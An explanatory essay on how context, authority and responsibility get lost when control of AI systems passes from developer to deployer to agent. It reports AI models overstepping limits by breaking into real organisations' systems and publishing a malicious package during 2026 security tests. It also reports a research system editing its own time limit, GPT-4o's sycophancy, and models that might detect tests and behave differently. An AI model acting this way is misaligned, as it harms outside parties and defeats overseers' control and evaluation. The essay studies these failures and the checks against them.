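# Loss of Situational Awareness When Control of AI Systems Changes Hands

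## What passes when control of an AI system changes hands

An AI system rarely stays under one actor's control from training to daily use. The organisation that trains the model or builds the system around it, called the developer, passes it to a deployer, which puts it to use and sets its task and local rules. Once the system is running, one program may give part of the work to another, and a person may have to take the work back when the software reaches a limit. Each of these is a handoff, in which control over a running task or system moves from a sender to a receiver.

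Loss of situational awareness at a handoff means the receiver starts with a poorer picture of the task than the sender had. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, encountered this problem in cockpits, power plants and hospitals before it arose with AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

Suppose a retailer runs a refund agent. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. A laboratory trained the model, and the retailer added a rule that refunds above 200 euros need a supervisor's approval. This arrangement is ordinary. Modular's *agent harnesses*, a page in a software vendor's handbook, includes a support agent that requests approval before a refund in its list of typical uses.

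### Perception, comprehension, projection

The standard account of situational awareness, by the engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three ascending levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what they will do next. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley names attention and working memory as the critical limits on what an operator can take in and interpret.

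Suppose a customer wants 260 euros back for a coffee machine, and the agent passes the case to a supervisor because the sum exceeds the limit. The agent already refunded 90 euros on the same machine last week.

- **Perception fails** if the supervisor's screen omits the 90 euros.
- **Comprehension fails** if the 90 euros does appear, as one line in a payment log, and she does not connect it with the machine that the customer now wants to return at full price.
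- **Projection fails** if she understands all of this and refuses the refund, but does not foresee that the agent will try the payment again in an hour, because the job still sits in its queue.

The sender can fix the first failure by supplying the missing fact, the second by explaining why the fact matters, and the third by stating what will happen if nobody steps in. Responding to every failure with more data may well make comprehension worse, because the receiver has little attention to spare.

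Critics have complained that the concept is circular, because investigators infer from a mistake that someone lost awareness, then cite the loss as the cause of the mistake. Answering this serious objection requires showing what information the receiver had and lacked without relying on how things turned out. This is partly easier with software, because an operator who keeps logs can read the exact text that reached a model. To investigate whether that text influenced the output, however, researchers can only study the model's behaviour. According to *AI Awareness* (2025), studies of language models assess the observable outcomes of the loop that Endsley's tradition describes as internal.

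### A narrower meaning in AI safety

In AI safety, "situational awareness" usually refers to a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) takes the term from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and describes it as the skill of working out which general knowledge is relevant to the model itself and the setting in which it runs, and using that knowledge when choosing actions. The paper distinguishes this skill from awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense.

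Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) give a stricter definition in *Taken out of context*. They count a model as situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, if it can recognise which of those stages it is in, and if this knowledge is self-locating. They illustrate the last condition with an amnesiac film star who reads in a newspaper that he needs daily medication, but won't look for it until it occurs to him that he may be the man in the story. They worry that a model with such knowledge could score well on safety tests and behave differently after deployment. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses the term "evaluation awareness" for one part of situational awareness, the capability to tell evaluation from deployment.

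The literature uses "situational awareness" inconsistently, sometimes for awareness of the environment and sometimes for a model's knowledge of itself. *AwarenessBench* (2026) cites Endsley, uses the term for awareness of the environment, and puts a model's view of itself in a separate category, self-awareness. Berglund and colleagues call situational awareness a form of self-awareness. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) defines the term in terms of self-knowledge, but in the next paragraph cites a test built on perception, comprehension and projection.

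Designers generally want a receiver to have as much of Endsley's kind of awareness as possible, while testers have reason to be wary of the other kind. A bad handoff can damage both. If the retailer moves its agent from a trial with dummy accounts to the live shop but leaves in the instruction that all payments are simulated, the agent may misjudge real payments because it has misjudged its own position. Both meanings therefore matter here, but "situational awareness" on its own will refer to Endsley's.

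### The actors and the machinery

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defines the deployer as the entity that operates an AI system and serves it to users, and notes that the deployer need not be the developer. In the refund case, the laboratory is a developer, the retailer is the deployer (and also a developer, if it built the system around the model), and the customer is the user. An orchestrator is an agent that divides up work, and a subagent is an agent that receives part of it. The human supervisor can approve, correct or stop what these agents do.

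The model is a large set of numbers, called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these as parameters that training updates step by step and that help determine the output for a given input. A language model turns text into more text and cannot pay anyone on its own. It becomes useful to the retailer as part of an AI system, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as one or more models combined with other components into an application.

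Four of those components matter for handoffs. The system prompt is the standing instruction that precedes the conversation. The context window is the most text the model can take into account at once. Tools are outside programs or services, such as the retailer's payment system. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and history and carries out its actions. Usage of "harness" varies. The AI company Anthropic treats it as a synonym for "scaffold", whereas *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reserves "scaffolding" for what assembles the agent before the first prompt. Hugging Face published *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) because practitioners kept confusing such terms.

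A refund moves through these parts in a loop:

1. The harness puts the system prompt, the conversation so far and a description of the tools into the context window.
2. The model produces text, perhaps a request to look up an order.
3. The harness parses that text and runs the command. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) identifies this step as the one that turns a model's output into real-world action.
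4. The result goes back into the context window, and the model produces its next step.

*AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) points out that whatever a tool returns becomes part of what the model works from later. Many harnesses compress the history when it outgrows the context window (compaction), and the same paper notes that this can remove critical facts.

The loop also shows where knowledge is stored. What the laboratory trained into the weights goes with the model to every deployer. The 200-euro rule exists outside the weights, as text in a context window, a check in the surrounding software, or both. A subagent that starts with an empty window has the laboratory's training but none of the retailer's information until something sends it.

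### Context, authority and responsibility

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses a description of control from management research: the capacity to initiate, constrain or terminate action. It separates control from oversight, which works through policy or after the event. For example, a supervisor who can stop a refund before it is paid has control, while a manager who reads the list of refunds every Friday has oversight.

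Context, authority and responsibility should pass together with control. Context is the facts, history, reasons and rules that a receiver needs to act as the sender would have wanted. Authority is permission to act, including to stop or change the system. Responsibility is the duty to see that a task is done properly and to answer for the outcome. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as assigning responsibility and authority as well as splitting a task into pieces.

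Context, permissions and responsibility can pass separately because each is transferred in a different way. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes a design in which each subagent starts with a fresh context and a separate allowlist determines which tools it can see. A programmer can add tools to the allowlist without adding anything to the context. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* also lists keeping the context and checking permissions as separate jobs of the harness. Contracts, job descriptions and law determine who is responsible, so changing a software setting does not transfer responsibility.

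A framework from research on human-machine systems shows what goes wrong when they separate. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, relate human control over AI-based systems to ability, authority, responsibility, autonomy and accountability. Frank Flemisch's group had earlier worked out the core of the scheme for highly automated cars, with four terms. Ability is the means or skill to perceive, to select an adequate action and to carry it out, and it includes resources such as time. Authority is what an actor may do. Control is actual influence over how the situation develops. Responsibility has a forward and a backward side: someone assigns it in advance, and others judge the actor by it afterwards. If each term stands for the share of a task that it covers, a sound arrangement satisfies

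responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

No one should be responsible for more than they are authorized to do, or authorized to do more than they are able to. In the most extreme violation, a machine does the whole task while a person keeps all the responsibility.

Context is not a separate item in this ordering, but it fits best under ability, because an actor who cannot perceive the relevant facts cannot choose an adequate action. On that reading, a handoff that transfers full authority but only half the context breaks the ordering even if no permissions change, because the receiver has the sender's full authority without the knowledge to use all of it well. The opposite fault occurs when a supervisor has all the facts about a payment but no means of stopping it, which leaves her with responsibility but no authority.

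The scheme also separates authority to act from authority to change who acts. The refund agent may pay up to 200 euros by itself. Above that sum, it may only propose that the supervisor decide, while she may take over at any time. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that whether a human should have final authority depends on the context, because human capabilities are limited too. A supervisor with eight seconds per case has authority over more than she can judge, and watching software work for long periods can reduce the awareness she would need.

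### Lost, held twice, or false

The most obvious failure at a handoff is that something is not passed on. Information is lost when the orchestrator tells the payment subagent to refund 260 euros but leaves out the rule about approval. Authority can be lost too, when the supervisor approves the refund but the payment tool still rejects it. Responsibility can be lost if the retailer and the laboratory each assume the other tested the model on refunds. Control is lost when each side thinks the other is in charge.

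Duplication means that two actors hold the same thing at once. For example, a supervisor pays a 260-euro refund by hand while the agent's payment job is still running, and the customer receives the money twice. Whether duplication is worse than having nobody in control depends on the task. In a highly automated car, having nobody steer is more dangerous because the car may crash, while two parties steering mostly annoys the driver. For refunds the ranking probably reverses, because a duplicate payment loses 260 euros while a missed one only delays the refund.

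A handoff can also pass on false information, which the receiver then believes. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked the flight, when the real outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The payment subagent can likewise report a refund as paid when it wasn't, and the orchestrator will tell the customer so. A receiver may notice that information is missing and ask for it, but a false report makes the information seem complete. If the orchestrator's instruction falsely states that a supervisor has approved the payment, the subagent will probably treat that as authorization and go ahead unless the payment tool checks for a record of the approval.

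### The refund agent's four transfers

| Transfer | Context | Authority | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory to retailer | What the model does reliably, where it fails, under what conditions the laboratory tested it | Permission to run the model for customer service, within the laboratory's terms | The laboratory for what it states about the model; the retailer for the use it chooses |
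| Retailer to orchestrator | The 200-euro rule and the reason for it, the returns policy, the customer's history | Refunds up to 200 euros; above that, only a request for approval | A named person at the retailer for how the agent behaves |
| Orchestrator to payment subagent | The order, the amount, earlier refunds on it, any approval and who gave it | One payment of that amount on that order | The subagent's duty to report the result; the orchestrator's duty to check it against the payment record |
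| Agent to supervisor | The customer's request, what the agent has done or promised, what is still pending | To approve, refuse or stop the agent | The supervisor for the decision, once she has taken over |

A program can have a duty to check or report, but it cannot be held accountable for a loss. Where the table lists a duty under an agent, some person or organisation is accountable for how the agent carries it out.

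The 200-euro rule takes a different form in each row. Nobody at the laboratory knows about the rule, so the laboratory can pass on only how well the model keeps to limits in its instructions. The retailer writes the rule into the system prompt, builds it into the payment tool as a check, or does both. The orchestrator has to turn it into terms for a single job that specify the order, the amount, and who approved it, if anyone. The supervisor is shown the case because of the rule, and if the case arrives without that reason, she may mistake it for a routine confirmation and approve it without scrutiny.

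## From developer to deployer

The laboratory that trained the refund agent's model knows what went into training, how the model scored on tests and which faults the testers found, while the retailer knows its returns policy, its customers and the reason for the 200-euro limit. Neither may know whether the model, with this prompt and payment tool, keeps to the limit when a customer argues for twenty minutes. Somebody has to test the model, prompt and tool together to find out.

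*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) describes this gap in Breeze, which the software company HubSpot sells to businesses that want to build their own agents. HubSpot's platform automatically selects one of OpenAI's models, and the business fills in templates that tell the agent what to do. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the business did not choose the underlying model and cannot inspect how it behaves.

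Testing the model on its own won't close the gap. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test by Sakana AI, which introduced a system for automating research in 2024. Users could set a time limit on experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. This failure requires a limit and write access to the code that contains it, so a test of the model that lacked either would have missed it. The retailer would face the same problem if it stored the 200-euro check somewhere the agent could edit.

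### What the documents carry

Most of what the laboratory knows reaches the retailer in documents, and the laboratory writes most of those for all its customers at once.

A system card is the developer's report on how it tested a model or product before release. OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites on a user's behalf, cover compliance with usage policies, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards), false statements, fairness, weapons and cyber risks, and autonomy. A retailer could learn a good deal about general hazards from results like these, but it would still have to measure for itself how often the model overspends when a customer pleads.

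The usage policy lists what customers may and may not do with the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 companies that develop foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) and found that all 13 state which uses they permit and prohibit. A usage policy gives customers the authority to use the model but very little context about it. The retailer learns that it may use the model for customer service, but not whether the model is good at it.

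Technical documentation explains how to call the model, what formats it accepts and which safeguards the developer recommends. Developers share this information fairly openly. Wan and colleagues compare companies on 15 major topics, and safeguards for downstream use, including guidance on responsible use, had the highest average score, at 75 per cent. But six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

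The system prompt goes in the other direction, from the retailer to the model. It leaves out whatever the retailer thought too obvious to write down, for example that two refunds of 150 euros on one order count as 300.

Contracts and terms of use set out each side's obligations, including how liability is divided among developer, deployer and user. All 13 companies publish terms of use. A negotiated contract can also include facts that no public document contains, and Passi and Singh advise deployers to require independent review, clear procedures for reporting failures, and access to records relevant to incidents. Without such a clause, the retailer may not learn of a fault that other customers have already encountered until its own agent encounters it.

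Deployers send little information back to developers. IBM and Writer, which both sell models to businesses, report that they lack key information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what purposes. A developer may therefore never learn that its model gives in to persistent customers.

### Control that stays with the developer

These documents describe a model at one moment, but the handoff continues after they arrive. With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and the retailer's software sends text and gets text back. The retailer controls the task, but the developer can still update the model, restrict who may use it or retire it. Five of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues examined release the weights of their flagship model openly. A retailer that downloads such a model can keep a copy that nobody outside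 changes, but the developer cannot monitor that copy or repair faults in it.

The deployer can also change the model's behaviour. A new sentence in the prompt or a new tool may be enough, since a model that could only look up orders poses different risks once it can issue payments. Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the model's weights by continuing its training on the deployer's own examples. Suppose the retailer fine-tunes the model on old conversations in which experienced staff approved refunds of 300 euros, with the supervisor's approval given by phone and so missing from the text. The model could learn to pay 300 euros without asking. The laboratory's test results would be of limited help in spotting this, because they describe the weights before the extra training.

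Fine-tuning also ties the deployer's knowledge to the developer's schedule. When OpenAI retires a base model, it also retires the fine-tuned versions. It is also phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to create new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. A retailer that fine-tuned a model on its returns policy would lose that training when the base model is retired, and could not repeat it on the self-serve platform. A rule in a prompt is easier to move, but deployers may still have to move it. OpenAI has set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for the reusable prompts that customers store on its platform, and tells them to put the content into their own application code.

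### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of how a developer can lose track of how its own model behaves.

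The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal, a score that steers training, based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

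The new version looked good on OpenAI's standard evaluation sets and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead because of the positive results. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began a full return to the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

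OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update proactively. It later conceded that its release notes had included too little information about what had changed. The programmer Willison (2025) called the company's first post on the rollback "relatively thin". OpenAI then promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models, along with their known limitations.

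ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product, so one company was both developer and deployer. OpenAI did not make clear in its account whether companies that called GPT-4o from their own software received the same change. If the retailer's agent ran on a model with such an update, it might be more willing on Friday than on Wednesday to agree that an angry customer deserves an exception, even though the prompt, the tools and the retailer's own code had not changed. The retailer would see refunds rise and would probably look for the cause in its own work.

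### How change notices work now

Developers now give fairly precise notice of retirements. The two companies below set different minimum periods.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | Six months for generally available models; three for specialised variants and image models; as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models |
| Exception | Safety or compliance concerns | None stated for the 60 days |
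| Who gets an email | Customers actively using the model | Customers with active deployments on Anthropic's own interface, the Claude API |

Notice periods do not always match the stated minimum. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, and did not explain the shorter period. Anthropic's notice for Claude Opus 4.5, dated 23 November 2026, runs for exactly 60 days.

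A notice can also reach an intermediary but not the people who need it. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers who use its models through a cloud platform should check the retirement dates themselves and not rely on an email. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of the service set their own retirement schedules. A retailer that bought its refund agent from a software vendor is even further removed from the developer, since the email would go to the vendor.

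Retirement is only one kind of change. In the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Requests to that version that include the setting return an error, and Anthropic recommends guiding the model through prompts instead. A retailer that had set the temperature low to make its agent more predictable loses that control. The retailer will find out at once because its requests fail, but it would get no error message if a change affected how readily the model gives in to customers.

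Deployers depend on change logs and their own tests to learn of such changes. All 13 companies in the transparency index publish a change log, but Wan and colleagues name six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, that disclose no protocol for versioning and retiring models. They warn that this can make it hard for those building on a model to understand changes or be sure they are using the right version. The early November 2026 entries in OpenAI's *Changelog* announce new models and features, such as outbound phone calls for all organisations. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests against the old and new models before they switch. The retailer's test requests ought to include one from a customer who keeps asking for 260 euros after being refused.

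### What EU law requires developers to pass on

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires part of this transfer of information from developer to deployer. Its lists of what must be transferred are a useful specification even where the requirement does not apply.

Article 13 concerns high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider, roughly the organisation that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, must give deployers instructions for use. Among other things, these have to cover:

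- the intended purpose, the accuracy and robustness that testing established, and known circumstances that could affect them;
- foreseeable uses and misuses that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- changes to the system that the provider planned in advance, at the time of its first conformity assessment;
- the measures for human oversight, including those that help deployers interpret the output;
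- expected lifetime and maintenance, including software updates, and where relevant how to collect and read the logs.

Article 53(1)(b) requires providers of general-purpose models to draw up documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that build systems on those models. The documentation must help these companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means of integration, and information on the training data. Annex XII has no separate entry for test results or known faults, so their disclosure depends on the general duty to convey limitations. Article 53 also protects trade secrets and exempts many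 open-source models from this documentation duty.

A refund agent would ordinarily fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 13 would not apply. Article 53 would require the laboratory to supply documentation if the retailer built the agent around the laboratory's model.

The duties also take effect at different times. Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, with a transition period until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

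### What developers publish

Two indexes measure how much developers make public. They don't cover what a developer tells a customer in confidence, so both probably understate what a large deployer with a negotiated contract receives. What a small retailer receives under standard terms is likely to be closer to what developers make public.

Staufer and colleagues selected 30 widely used agents from 95 candidates. They recorded 45 facts about each as of 31 December 2025, using public documents and correspondence with developers, and ran no tests of their own. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and the developers had four weeks to send corrections, though only four of the 30 made substantive comments. Eight of the 45 facts concern safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. The share missing was 66 per cent for agents that businesses configure,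 60 per cent for agents that operate a browser and 44 per cent for chat products. A missing entry does not confirm that a test was never run, because a company may have run one without publishing the result.

According to the same index, developers disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. Only four agents have their own system card (one of the paper's case studies counts two), while other documentation covers only the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues argue that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers and regulators, because safety also depends on tools, memory and planning.

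Wan and colleagues scored each of the 13 companies behind the models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the other six with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every item independently, agreeing in 89.4 per cent of cases, and the companies could then contest the results. The average was just under 41 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. The average in 2024 was 58, but only nine indicators carried over unchanged, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. The fall is therefore poor evidence of how much companies' behaviour changed, although the researchers record cases in which a company stopped disclosing something it had disclosed before.

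For a deployer the individual items are more telling than the total.

| What the developer discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| A change log | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Deployers therefore get plenty of evidence about what a model can do and much less about when it fails. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that developers of leading models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks. The last row weakens even the evidence of ability, because a model that has seen the test questions in training may score better on the test than it performs in use.

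### Why developers withhold, and the replies

Anthropic and Google cite security as one reason they don't disclose more on some of the indicators where they fall short. Wan and colleagues reply that the disclosure they ask for would do little or no harm to security, and point out that both companies already describe how they protect their weights from theft, which is about as sensitive as any subject in the index. This is a fair answer for weight protection, but it doesn't show that disclosure on every other item would be equally harmless.

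Commercial and legal interests are probably stronger. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies treat their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage, that copyright suits discourage them from describing their training data, and that disclosing risks could invite lawsuits from harmed customers. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. But IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite 3 models at about $10 million, and a company with far more invested in a single model may have more to lose. One company told the researchers that this kind of transparency is not appropriate for firms that sell to enterprises, although the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on enterprise customers.

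The concern about misuse is that a description of weak points helps attackers as well as customers. Staufer and colleagues answered this objection to their own index by saying that they report only public information. A laboratory that knows of an unpublished weakness cannot give that answer. It could warn customers in confidence, but a warning sent to thousands will not stay confidential for long. It could also describe the conditions under which the model fails without giving the exact inputs that cause the failure.

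These reasons do not apply equally to everything a deployer might want to know. Developers disclose least about subjects such as training data and computing power, which are of little use to the retailer. It would gain more from knowing how reliably the model keeps to limits in its instructions and when an update has changed that. Neither fact would help a competitor much in building the model, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold them. Fear of liability is a better reason from the laboratory's point of view, since an injured customer could use a written list of known faults as evidence.

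## A transfer that failed: the Anthropic and Irregular security tests of 2026

A sender can also pass on false information in good faith. Anthropic did this in a series of security tests in 2026, when it told its own models that they had no internet access. The models did have access, and several of them broke into the systems of real organisations.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Developers run them before release to find out how much harm an attacker could do with a model. Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv, built the environment for these tests, and Anthropic supplied the models and the prompt. Anthropic also left out the safeguards against cyberattacks that it ships with released models, to measure what the models could do without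 them. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

### What each party believed

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The machines had live internet access because of a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, and neither company knew. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude, Anthropic's family of models, could look for the flag, an omission that would probably have been harmless in a sealed environment.

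| | Anthropic | Irregular | The model, judging by its written reasoning | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None | None, because it meant to isolate the tests | None at first; later a simulated internet, or a permitted part of the exercise | The machines had live access |
| Systems within reach | All part of the exercise | All part of the exercise | Nearly all part of the exercise | Some belonged to outside organisations |
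| Permission to attack | Covered the practice targets | Covered the practice targets | Covered whatever it could reach | No outside organisation had agreed |

Each mistaken belief supported the next. If the machines could not reach the internet, everything the model found had to belong to the exercise, and the instruction to attack covered it. The false belief that the machines were offline also made contrary evidence easier to dismiss. Security exercises often contain realistic details, so a convincing company website could have been made for the exercise. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours without a human turn, so nobody was there to correct the model.

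### How the error came to light

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached Hugging Face's systems. Irregular's environment, however, was open from the start. Anthropic began to review its own tests on 23 July and halted all cyber evaluations the same day. It identified three incidents on 24 July, notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. Of the 141,006 runs reviewed, six had led to break-ins, four of them at the same organisation. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

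Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a break-in from January that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, bringing the total to seven runs. The July search had missed the break-in, and Anthropic did not notice it for about seven months, until after it had assembled more transcripts in August for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A further search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

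### One supplier, four laboratories

Irregular tested models for other developers too. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in late July about what it regards as a single issue. The companies disclosed their cases separately, and Google did so last. According to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian report based on one by CNBC, Meta learned of its case from Irregular and promised a full retrospective once it had established the facts. Irregular credits Anthropic with raising the problem first, so Meta, at least, depended on a competitor's review to find out what its own model had done.

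Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure. He says in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* that staff had not set up the isolation guards as intended, and that the fix took less than a day. CTech reports that Irregular's own investigation traced everything to one scenario about a malicious employee, for which its engineers had invented a company name that happened to match a real domain. OpenAI describes the same coincidence in a post that Willison (2026) quotes.

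That account does not fit all of Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic wrote that its three incidents involved three different scenarios, and a shared name explains only one of them. The open connection is more likely to be the common cause, with the name determining which company a model then came across. Irregular has given outsiders little evidence to settle the matter. Woodward, a critic quoted in The Record, objects that Irregular's post-mortem lacks dates and contains nothing an outside reader could disprove.

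### Three models and the same false premise

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. In four runs it failed to get the flag from its practice target, then found a real company with nearly the same name. It copied credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In two of the runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

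Anthropic later replayed one of these transcripts and inserted questions. Opus 4.7 correctly answered that the company was real in 89 per cent of samples, but wrongly answered that it had authorisation in 75 per cent. When Anthropic asked who had granted that authorisation, the model conceded every time that it had none. Evidence about permission also affected its behaviour more than evidence that the company was real. A record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model acted against it (67 per cent, compared with 69). A notice prohibiting access cut the rate to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read and changed nothing. An explicit note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

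Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and noted early on that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned its way back to the false premise that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems around it showed the year as 2026. When outside security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

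An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, did investigate. After the environment automatically shut down its target machine at 24 hours, the model ran a long series of tests on the internet it could reach, concluded that this internet was a replica, and broke into an outside system. It later recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

In July, Anthropic noted that the model that stopped was the newest of the three, which was consistent with more advanced models responding better. It cautioned that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison, and its later work supports that caution. When Anthropic replayed the research model's transcript from the moment it recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built afterwards, Mythos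 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent, but the older Opus 4.7 did so in 22 per cent. Anthropic warns against reading a precise ranking into these figures, because an automated tester was trying to provoke harm, but they do not show steady improvement with each release.

### Was it the set-up or the model?

Anthropic concluded in July that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the set-up was more at fault than the models' own tendencies. The models had been told in the prompt that they had no internet access, so they had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. But Anthropic conceded in the same post that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. If that is right, a truthful prompt would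 have removed only one cause of the incidents.

Anthropic tested this by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, in 1 per cent of the model's actions, its reasoning clearly identified evidence that the systems were real. The model could recognise this evidence but interpreted it differently after working for hours on the assumption that nothing was real.

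Anthropic also edited the transcript just before the model committed to publishing the package. With stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that possibility in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45 per cent. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped every attempt by that route.

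Anthropic has since revised its first conclusion. It says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its evidence was what Claude had written, and it now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. It also regrets omitting from Mythos 5's final training some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Employees had found the version trained without them much more usable.

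A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, weakens the operational reading for Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model still took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports the institute's finding that the model continued even after testers told it that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. In replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. All the models had the same context, so false context can't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour.

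The operational reading is stronger for Opus 4.7, which mostly held back once it had clear notice that it lacked permission. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment, which seems right. METR's review may independently establish how much the models contributed to the incidents. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight-week review and gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covers the company's use of AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that it is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

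### Which checks would have caught the error

A connection test before the run would have shown that the environment was not isolated. In such a test, somebody tries to reach an outside address from inside the environment, and the exercise does not start if anything answers. The test has to be run from every machine that the model might take over. The research model got out through its targets, so a test from its starting point alone would probably have found nothing. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify isolation before every evaluation and to have the model itself try to escape, under close human supervision. Similarly, before the retailer tells its refund agent that payments are simulated, it can send one euro through the payment tool and check whether the money leaves its bank account.

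Written assurances would not have caught the error, because both companies thought the environment was sealed and would have signed them. Looking up the fictional company's name would have exposed the match that led Opus 4.7 to its victim, but the connection would have stayed open for the other models.

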